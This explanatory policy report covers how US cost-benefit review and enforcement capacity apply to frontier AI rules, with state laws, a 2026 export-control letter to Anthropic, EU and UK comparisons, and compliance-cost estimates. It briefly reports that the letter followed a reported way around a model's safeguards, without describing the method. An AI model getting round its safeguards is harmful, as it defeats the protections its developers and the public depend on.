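# Cost-benefit review of frontier AI rules and the enforcement capacity of AI regulators

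## What is cost-benefit review, and what do frontier AI rules require?

Cost-benefit review requires a government agency to estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation, and to have someone outside the agency check the estimate, before the regulation takes effect. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, does the checking. Ronald Reagan set up the system by executive order in 1981, and every president since has kept some form of it.

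Frontier AI rules, which are much newer, are binding requirements on the developers of frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A handful of companies develop such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so most of the binding requirements so far come from US states and the European Union.

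### Statutes, rules, guidance and promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called S.B. 53, is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

An agency rule, or regulation, is a requirement that an agency writes under authority a statute gives it. A valid rule binds people and courts as firmly as a statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The Office of the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) states that an agency may not go beyond its statutory authority.

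Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or how the agency intends to act. An agency can issue it without first asking for public comment, and it creates no new legal duties. A voluntary commitment is weaker still because it is only a company's promise. For instance, twenty AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, but a signatory that ignores them does not break any rule.

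These categories can overlap. The EU AI Act is a statute that places four broad duties on frontier developers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. The order requiring cost-benefit review therefore binds agencies, not companies, and a later president can revoke it.

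### One rule from statute to enforcement

Congress has not told the Commerce Department to make developers test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release. If it did, the rule would follow a well-established process.

The department would draft a rule within its statutory authority, then tell OIRA what it was planning. OIRA would decide whether the rule was "significant" under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which Bill Clinton signed to replace Reagan's order and which still governs review. A rule is significant if, among other things, it raises novel legal or policy issues. A testing requirement for frontier AI would almost certainly qualify on that ground alone, and the department would have to give OIRA an assessment of the requirement's costs and benefits.

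Rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more fall into a higher tier, for which the agency must produce a full impact analysis setting out the proposed rule's estimated costs, benefits and alternatives. Joe Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), a memorandum that Jeffrey Clark wrote as OIRA's acting head, uses $100 million again. A rule can also qualify below the threshold. The Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers for its own staff, treats a rule as economically significant if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, competition or jobs.

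Next the department would send OIRA the draft and the analysis. OIRA passes them to other agencies and White House offices, collects objections, and ordinarily has up to 90 days for the review. Companies and campaigners can ask for a meeting. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, writes in *Engaging in Regulation* that these meetings usually last no more than 30 minutes, and that officials ask questions but will not discuss what is in the draft. OIRA can send a rule back if the analysis is inadequate, if it does not support the standard the agency chose, or if the rule conflicts with the president's priorities. The last ground is unrelated to economics and shows that review is also a means of presidential control.

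After OIRA finishes its review, the department publishes the proposed rule and its economic analysis and invites comments, typically for at least 30 days. Under Executive Order 12866, the comment period should be 60 days in most cases. The department must read the comments and may change the rule in response, then sends the final version to OIRA for another review. It then publishes the final rule with its answers to the comments, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

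Opponents can still go to Congress, which has a fast-track procedure for overturning new rules, or to court. The order gives nobody a right to sue, so a company would rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, and argue that the department had exceeded its authority, skipped a required step, or acted in an "arbitrary or capricious" way. If the rule survives, department staff have to check whether developers are obeying it.

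### The test, and what goes into the analysis

Under the core requirement of Executive Order 12866, an agency may propose or adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". Reagan's order had required benefits to *outweigh* costs. "Justify" leaves room for benefits that nobody can quantify, and Executive Order 12866 states that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify but still essential to consider. Among the available options, the agency should choose the one with the largest net benefits, unless the statute requires something else.

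Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit method, first requires an agency to identify the problem it is solving, usually a market failure. For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is that a developer bears only part of the harm its model might do to other people. Clark warns agencies not to assume that a market failure exists, and wants them to measure its extent.

The next step is to set the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. This is easy to get wrong for AI because many leading developers already publish safety policies and test their models. If they would continue anyway, a rule requiring these practices adds little cost and little benefit, and an agency that credited the rule with all the industry's testing would overstate its benefit. But companies can drop voluntary practices when competition intensifies, so a baseline that assumes they never will is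 also a guess.

The agency must also compare the rule with alternatives, such as a stricter version, a looser one, or not regulating at all. For the testing rule, the alternatives might include a higher size threshold or a duty to publish test results without a duty to test.

The costs of a rule include what developers spend on compliance, what the government spends on running the rule, any loss of productivity or competition, and whatever people give up because of it. **The forgone benefits of AI therefore count as costs of the rule, and the harms it prevents count as its benefits.** If the testing rule delayed a new model by two months, the extra work that users would have done with it in those months would be a cost. If the tests led the developer to fix a model that would otherwise have helped someone attack a power grid, the damage avoided would be a benefit.

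Rules that only require disclosure, such as publishing a safety policy, improve safety indirectly, when customers, journalists or employees push the company into safer practices. Under Clark's guidance for such cases, an agency that counts the eventual safety gain must count the cost of those practices as well as the cost of publishing.

Costs and benefits also arrive at different times, so the agency discounts later ones. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit of B dollars arriving in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today. Clark asks for results at both 3% and 7%. Avoiding a billion dollars of harm ten years from now is worth about $744 million today at 3% and $508 million at 7%. For harm avoided next year, the figures are $971 million and $935 million. The choice of rate therefore matters much less to people who expect the dangers of AI soon than to people who expect them in decades.

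These methods will not work for some effects. The agency should describe those effects in words and present the uncertainty openly. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, Circular A-4 calls for a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty. The agency can also use break-even analysis, which estimates how much harm a rule would have to prevent for its benefits to equal its costs.

### What frontier AI rules ask of developers

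The lightest kind of frontier AI rule requires a developer to write and publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found this requirement in all of them. California's version applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The EU sets the threshold for its main duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and can designate individual smaller models as subject to them.

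Incident reporting requires a little more of developers, who must notice that something has gone wrong and tell the government quickly. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. New York's general limit is 72 hours. The EU code has four deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

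In an audit, an outside evaluator examines the model or checks whether the company has done what it said it would. The rules differ on whether audits are required. Illinois S.B. 315 requires them. California's legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The EU code requires outside evaluation by default but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find qualified experts.

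The burden of testing before release depends on who runs the tests and what happens if the model fails. EU law requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The wider scheme for early government access that the White House set up in June 2026 is also voluntary. A binding rule could require developers to wait for the test results before releasing a model.

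Licensing is the most burdensome kind of rule. A developer would need the government's permission before building or releasing a model. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Political support has since shifted away from strict rules, and CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while laws closer to existing industry practice passed. This also affects cost-benefit estimates, because a rule that copies what companies already do will appear to add little cost over the baseline and may not achieve much.

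### Enforcement capacity

These rules have no effect unless developers comply with them. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, skills, access and legal powers an agency has to detect and correct violations. An agency with a large budget but no right to see a company's test results may never learn that the company skipped the tests. Even with that right, it would need people who can tell whether the tests were any good.

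A rule's value depends partly on how likely the agency is to enforce it, as a rough calculation shows. The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping the required tests, and the fine is $10 million. If the agency catches and fines one violator in five, the expected penalty is $2 million, so skipping the tests saves money. If it catches and fines three in five under the same rule, the expected penalty is $6 million, and testing is cheaper. Companies also care about their reputations, and some would test regardless, but an impact analysis that assumes full compliance will overstate both the benefits and the compliance costs of a rule that nobody can enforce.

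The work required of the agency also depends on the kind of rule. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a safety framework, but checking whether the company follows it takes technical staff with access to its records. Schuett and colleagues argue that a broad principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" costs more to enforce than a specific instruction, because the regulator has to judge each case. They still recommend starting mostly with broad principles, since the risks are poorly understood and detailed instructions would soon be out of date. They also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, so they want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. Otherwise, agencies would have to judge cases under broad principles without enough expertise or information to do it well.

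### The argument about review

Supporters of cost-benefit review think it disciplines agencies. In *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation*, Hahn and Sunstein complained that agencies set priorities badly, overlooked side effects and sometimes imposed high costs for small benefits. They wanted more and better analysis. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) add that a published analysis gives Congress, the courts and the public something specific to criticise.

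Critics of review mainly worry that it favours whatever is easy to count. This problem is more serious for safety rules than for tax and benefit rules. Businesses can usually tell an agency roughly what new equipment or extra staff will cost, but the value of preventing a disaster is much harder to state. Greg Leiserson of New York University's Tax Law Center has a different objection. He wants to end the review requirement for tax and benefit rules because, according to The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation*, he thinks the formal method slows and distorts the work there. His proposal does not extend to safety rules.

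In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on emissions from gas turbines. It continued to report costs and savings to business in dollars but declined to put a dollar value on the health effects, saying that the estimates were too uncertain. McCabe (2026), who helped write such rules at the agency under Barack Obama, objects in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that this leaves out one side of the comparison. Fraas and colleagues, who strongly support cost-benefit review, also object. They make a similar criticism of Donald Trump's 2025 order, which requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and offset its costs but does not require them to consider benefits.

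The turbine case is therefore better evidence against doing only half of a cost-benefit analysis than against doing one at all. It is still a bad sign for frontier AI rules, because the agency found the uncertainty too great even with decades of health data on air pollution, and there is no such record for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The bias need not always run against regulation, though, because the largest cost of a strict AI rule may be the forgone benefits of better models, which are also hard to count.

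According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*, agencies do not typically base their decisions on the results of cost-benefit analysis alone. The analysis is one of several inputs, alongside the statute and the administration's priorities.

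## Which AI rules must pass cost-benefit review, and which escape it?

Cost-benefit review in the United States applies to rules that a federal agency writes for a whole class of people or companies. It does not apply to statutes, presidential orders, instructions addressed to one company, or companies' voluntary promises. Almost everything that American governments did about frontier AI in 2026 took one of these exempt forms. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission assesses statutes when it first proposes them, but much of what lawmakers add afterwards goes unassessed.

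| Measure | Legal form | Does cost-benefit review apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rules under the frontier AI bills now in Congress | Federal agency rule | Yes |
| AI rules from the Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies | Federal agency rule | Yes, since April 2025 |
| A published export rule covering all AI developers | Federal agency rule | Yes, if significant |
| The June 12 export-control letter to Anthropic | Instruction to one company | No |
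| The voluntary testing framework of June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | Probably not |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | State statutes | No |
| Later New York rules under its law | State agency rule | Yes, under state law |
| The EU AI Act as proposed in 2021 | Draft statute | Yes |
| The EU's duties for general-purpose models | Amendments to that draft | No |

### What changed in 2025

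For more than four decades, OIRA did not review the rules of independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had partly insulated from presidential control. Trump ended that exception in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Clark gave the agencies until April 21 of that year to comply in full, and exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Making an AI regulator independent therefore no longer keeps its rules out of review. Congress would have to write an exemption into the statute.

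Calling a rule "guidance" does not exempt it from review either. Clark counts guidance as reviewable if it applies generally and the agency intends it to affect how regulated parties behave. If CAISI planned to publish a testing standard that it expected every developer to follow, OIRA could ask to see it first. Clark also reads the "novel legal or policy issues" test to include concerns under the major questions doctrine, by which courts expect an agency to show clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

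Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, except those on the import or export of non-defense goods and services. A general rule on exporting commercial AI models would therefore still go to OIRA for review.

The ten-for-one repeal requirement comes from Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025. Its exemptions are wider than those for ordinary review, covering national security, homeland security, military and foreign affairs functions. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon might have to go through ordinary review but be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement. A rule about AI-assisted consumer fraud would probably face both. This gives agencies a reason to present AI rules as national security measures, whatever their main purpose.

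The same order, Executive Order 14192, also changed how agencies do the analysis by restoring the 2003 version of Circular A-4. The Biden administration had rewritten the circular in November 2023, replacing the 3% and 7% discount rates with a default of 2%, letting agencies give extra weight to effects on poorer people, and giving them more room to count effects outside the United States. Avoiding a billion dollars of harm ten years from now is worth about $820 million today at 2%, compared with about $740 million at 3% and $510 million at 7%. The change on foreign effects may matter more for frontier AI. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model would also harm people in other countries, but under the 2003 circular agencies focus the analysis on people in the United States and report effects elsewhere separately.

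The White House has also issued one document specifically about regulating AI, the November 2020 memorandum M-21-06. It told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of any AI rule, to consider alternatives such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards, and not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard. It also asked agencies to publish plans by May 2021, but few did. The memorandum's present status is unclear, and the main White House memoranda on AI since then have dealt with the government's own use of the technology. Whether it still applies makes little difference, because it created no separate review, and an AI rule would go to OIRA under Executive Order 12866 with or without it.

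### Voluntary testing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier AI, on June 2, 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's two main steps. National security agencies would build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

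The order needed no cost-benefit review, because the president is not an agency. Whether the framework needed review is less clear. Agencies designed it, it applies to developers generally, and it is meant to change what they do before a release, so it looks much like guidance as Clark defines it. But a developer that stays out breaks no rule, and the National Security Agency, which leads the testing, is part of the Defense Department and could invoke the military exemption. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the framework. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it.

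The Center for American Progress considers the scheme voluntary in name only, and some evidence supports this. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. No agency had to estimate what everyone else lost by waiting or what harm the delay prevented, though a binding rule with the same effect would have required both estimates.

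The White House accord of September 2026 is even less like a rule. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors.

### The June 12 letter

The year's strongest federal action was mandatory, and it also escaped review. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) points out that in practice this meant withdrawing Fable 5 from the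 public. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick later lifted the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models then presented. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

The instrument is called an "is-informed" letter because it informs a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, along with a section of the department's export regulations.

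Several duties of analysis would normally apply to a restriction this large, and the letter avoided them on different grounds:

- **Public notice and comment.** The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. This exemption would have covered a published rule as well as a letter.
- **Effects on small businesses.** The Regulatory Flexibility Act generally requires this analysis only where the law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule for comment. Here it did not.
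- **OIRA review.** Executive Order 12866 covers general rules on non-defense exports. The letter escaped because it was addressed to one company.
- **The ten-for-one requirement.** Executive Order 14192 defines a rule broadly enough to include some orders to a single company, but its national security exemption would cover this one.

The restriction did not go to OIRA because Commerce issued it as a letter. If Commerce had published the same restriction as a rule for every developer with a comparable model, it would have had to send OIRA an assessment of costs and benefits, though it could still have skipped public comment.

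Export-control law has economic tests of its own. Under the 2018 Act, US policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. The Act also sets up an interagency process, with public comment, to identify which emerging technologies need controls and consider how controls would affect their development in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the June action had no interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had already published a letter asking Commerce to identify its legal authorities and its method of evaluation. A company would struggle to enforce these tests in court because the Act removes most of the usual grounds for judicial review.

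An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions the legal basis for a separate reason, which is that giving someone access to a model may not count as an "export." Commerce might have avoided that problem by putting advanced models on its list of controlled items, but the category for them was part of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Without that general rule, the administration then had to improvise for a particular case.

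Cost-benefit review could at least have forced Commerce to explain why it chose a near-total withdrawal over a narrower step, such as making Anthropic fix the weakness that prompted the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed a reported way around the model's safeguards, with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. But a department that believes a publicly released model is dangerous can hardly wait months for an impact analysis. In an emergency, Executive Order 12866 allows agencies to complete only as much of the review process as is practicable. It does not provide for a proper analysis afterwards, though that might suit a three-week restriction better.

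### Why the state laws needed no review

California, New York and Illinois imposed their duties on frontier developers by statute. Their legislatures, like Congress, could do so without an impact analysis, and OIRA has no authority over states. Legislative committees often estimate what a bill will cost the state government, which is much narrower than estimating what it will cost or save everyone else.

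Rules that state agencies write to fill in the details of a law can face economic review. In California, an agency that expects a regulation to have an economic impact above $50 million in a year must prepare a full assessment and submit it to the Department of Finance, as the state's privacy regulator did for its rules on automated decisions. New York agencies must publish a statement of a rule's needs, benefits, costs and alternatives. Illinois agencies submit proposed rules to a committee of legislators, who can ask for an economic analysis.

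Whether economic review will apply to frontier AI depends on how much rulemaking the statutes permit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that New York's law gives the state power to write rules, while California's provides for regular recommendations on updating its definitions. Bullock writes that the Illinois law does not explicitly grant rulemaking power. New York is therefore the most likely of the three to produce a frontier AI rule that goes through economic review.

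A statute that leaves nothing to an agency avoids review permanently, but its requirements can remain vague. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards in a field that has few, and no agency has clear authority to specify them. Bullock expects companies to favour whichever auditors cause them the least trouble. He also observes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. Detailed agency rules could prevent this, but they would be subject to review.

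### What Congress might add

Federal rules of this kind would need a new statute. The most detailed plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would establish CAISI in law and let its director write binding rules on licensing outside auditors, what audits must contain, and fees. The Commerce Secretary would write the rules on transparency, including minimum standards for safety frameworks and methods for assessing catastrophic risk.

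The sections granting these powers do not require a cost-benefit analysis. They do not exempt the rules from OIRA either, so Executive Order 12866 would apply by default, because CAISI would be part of an ordinary executive department. The Secretary's rules and the fee rules would also have to follow the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 might separately require a statement of costs and benefits if companies' costs were high enough. That statute has its own national security exemption. **On the draft's text, then, CAISI's rules would face review, but because of an executive order that a president could revoke.**

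The cost-benefit test in the draft applies to models. Auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For each company, an auditor would have to make a comparison at least as difficult as the one the agency would make for the rule.

Two other provisions would complicate the agency's analysis. The transparency section and the power to write rules under it would expire three years after enactment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds the same three-year limit on the audit section. If rulemaking took a year, the rules would have about two years to produce benefits, unless Congress renewed them. The estimated benefits of a rule against rare disasters would be much smaller over two years than over twenty. The draft would also bar CAISI from publishing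 information that developers share with it unless they consent, and bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. The agency might therefore be unable to use some of the best evidence about models in an impact analysis.

Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They introduced its frontier provisions in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This version gives the rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI's director. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the power as narrow. The bill's rulemaking section again neither requires cost-benefit analysis nor exempts the rules from OIRA review, but it does require the Under Secretary to consider the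 likely effect on developers when raising the thresholds for coverage.

It also gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. OIRA's two reviews can take up to 90 days each and the usual comment period adds 60, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rules. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies facing a statutory deadline too short for normal review must follow the review procedures as far as practicable. The analysis will probably be quick and thin. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security only 90 days to write rules on shutting down AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

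The FRONTIER Act would also replace improvised action with a formal emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. OIRA would not review these orders because they would be addressed to particular developers. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where needed, and state their factual basis in writing. The developer could get a hearing and then go to court. The section does not require anyone to estimate what a suspension would cost users.

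The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the bill would have stopped the June 12 letter. Commerce could argue that it acted on a different ground, to prevent the diversion of technology to foreign adversaries, but the bill covers any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

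As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With that change, states could continue to pass laws that go beyond the federal rules without federal cost-benefit review.

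### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's policy is to prepare an impact assessment before it proposes major legislation. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes members from outside the Commission, checks the assessment. The board rejected the first version of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the Act. The assessment compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, and favoured binding rules for high-risk uses with voluntary codes for the rest.

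That analysis covered uses such as AI in recruitment, but not the duties that now apply to frontier developers, because those were not in the Commission's proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. The European Parliament added its own in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Negotiators settled the final duties that December, including the threshold of 10^25 operations. Under a 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary", and neither produced a full impact assessment of these.

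Changes that loosen AI rules can also escape review. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, had no full impact assessment. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 with a staff working document that set out the reasons for the changes and the expected savings. The Commission treated the amendments as targeted simplification of rules that it had already assessed. But postponing the duties for high-risk systems also postpones any protection those duties provide, and a full assessment would have had to compare that loss with the savings to business.

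In the United Kingdom, departments prepare impact assessments for both statutes and the regulations made under them, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee examines the larger ones. The government published an assessment with its March 2023 white paper on AI, even though the paper proposed to rely on existing regulators and created no new legal duties at first. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. There is therefore no frontier AI rule to assess, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

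### Does review push governments away from formal rules?

The American record in 2026 seems to support what critics of review often argue, that it pushes officials towards letters, guidance and private deals by making formal rules slow and laborious, but several other explanations fit the record at least as well.

Most importantly, no agency had the authority to write the obvious rule, a mandatory licensing scheme. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one in June without relying on an existing statute or obtaining a new one, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. With no statute to implement, the administration could choose only between a voluntary scheme and none, and abolishing OIRA would not have given it other options.

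Urgency explains the June 12 letter better than a wish to avoid analysis. Bullock describes a government surprised by a model's capabilities and forced to assemble a response from powers designed for other purposes. Politics mattered too. Brennan Center (2026) sees the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with the security risks it could no longer ignore. Secrecy is another reason, since an agency cannot easily publish an economic analysis of a classified benchmark.

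OIRA works for the president, so its review is unlikely to stop a White House that wants an AI rule. Public comment, the courts, and a published analysis that opponents can attack are bigger obstacles. These may well push officials towards informal measures, but they come mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act and would remain if cost-benefit review ended.

Comparisons with other governments support the same conclusion. Commerce was subject to the same Executive Order 12866 under Biden, yet it proposed a rule in 2024 requiring frontier developers to report on their training and safety tests, and it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Both times it believed a statute authorized it to act. Britain has no equivalent of OIRA but still uses voluntary testing, and the EU put the details of its duties for frontier developers in a voluntary code despite having a binding statute.

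Review may still have a small effect on how Commerce chooses to regulate. Export-control law lets Commerce either send a letter to one company or issue a general rule, and only the rule goes to OIRA. One letter sent in an emergency is weak evidence that officials chose it to avoid review. A series of letters imposing the same condition on one developer after another would be much stronger evidence, because by then Commerce would have had the time and authority to write a rule.

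## How are the costs of an AI rule estimated, and how reliable are the estimates?

Agencies usually estimate what a rule will cost by counting the hours of work it creates. They multiply the number of firms the rule covers (N) by the hours each firm needs to comply (h) and the hourly wage of the people doing the work (w):

First-year cost = N × h × w

Later years usually cost less, because firms have already set up their systems. If the first year costs C, each later year costs a fraction k of that, and the discount rate is r, the total over ten years is:

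Total = C + kC/(1 + r) + kC/(1 + r)^2 + … + kC/(1 + r)^9

The arithmetic is easy, but agencies often have to guess the numbers that go into it, especially N and h.

### California's assessment

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for California's privacy regulator in August 2024, used this method to estimate the costs of a package of privacy rules. Some of the rules covered automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The package applies to ordinary businesses that use personal data, not to frontier developers, but the assessment shows how the method works on an AI-related rule.

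One of the duties was to assess the privacy risks of certain uses of personal data. After talking to people in industry, the economists estimated that this would take each firm an extra 120 hours. They could not tell how firms would divide the work among staff, so they averaged the wages of office workers ($25.91 an hour), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The average was $56.40 an hour, which brought the cost to $6,768 per firm.

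Firms would also have to tell people when they used automated decision-making, let them opt out, and explain the decisions on request. The economists assumed this would take a software developer 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. They based the hours largely on their own judgement that the work would take four to six hours a day for 60 working days.

California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but nobody knew how many of them the new duties would apply to. The economists calculated the cost if the duties applied to 25%, 50% or 100% of them, then used the average of the three costs.

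| Share of businesses | Number | Risk assessments, first year | Automated-decision duties, first year (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,431 million |
| Average | | $207 million | $835 million |

The estimates assume that annual costs after the first year start at 30% of the first-year cost and fall gradually to 15%. For risk assessments, this means $62 million a year falling to $31 million. The ten-year total before discounting is therefore between $0.49 billion and $0.76 billion for risk assessments, and between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion for automated-decision duties.

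The discount rate matters little here because so much of the cost comes in the first year. The upper total for risk assessments is $689 million at 3% and $610 million at 7%. The number of firms matters much more, since going from 25% to 100% of businesses quadruples the cost.

The 120 hours cover only the organising and record-keeping that the new rules would add to existing law. Behnke and colleagues write that a complete risk assessment typically occupies several employees for months. They also left out the revenue firms would lose by abandoning some uses of data, because a use whose risks to consumers outweigh its benefits should already be illegal under laws against unfair business practices.

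This is the right way to set a baseline if firms obey existing law. If many do not, the new rule may finally make them do the months of work. It would then cost them far more than $6,768, but its benefits would also be larger.

The whole package would have cost $3.5 billion in the first year, before California narrowed the rules. Quoting this figure as the cost of regulating AI can be misleading, because $2.0 billion of it was for cybersecurity audits and only about a quarter was for automated decisions.

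The economists then put the $3.5 billion into a model of the state's economy, which predicted $31 billion less investment, $50 billion less output and 98,000 fewer jobs at first, followed by a recovery. They explain that investment in the model responds strongly to the initial fall in profits. It is hard to see why firms would cut investment by almost nine dollars for every dollar of a mostly one-time cost. The timing also exaggerates the shock, because the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* places the full $3.5 billion in 2027, although firms would have had until 2029 to finish their first audits.

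Estimates like these are more useful for comparing versions of a rule than for predicting its total cost. Behnke and colleagues found that a stricter package would cost 83% more and a looser one 31% less. If their estimates of the hours required are off by a similar proportion for every version, the comparison still holds.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent is the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify the department every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then send questions about the company's training plans, its security, who owned the model's weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), and its safety test results.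 The company would have 30 days to answer.

Commerce estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. Commerce didn't explain how it arrived at its estimate of the hours or convert them into dollars. At the wage California used for software developers, the 5,000 hours would cost about $456,000 a year, or about $30,000 for each of the 15 companies.

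Industry groups said this figure was far too low. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, said the same based on its members' experience and raised concerns about start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and listed the teams that would have to contribute, including those that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them for dangerous behaviour, forecast demand and handle legal work. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while the other two groups would have accepted reports every six months.

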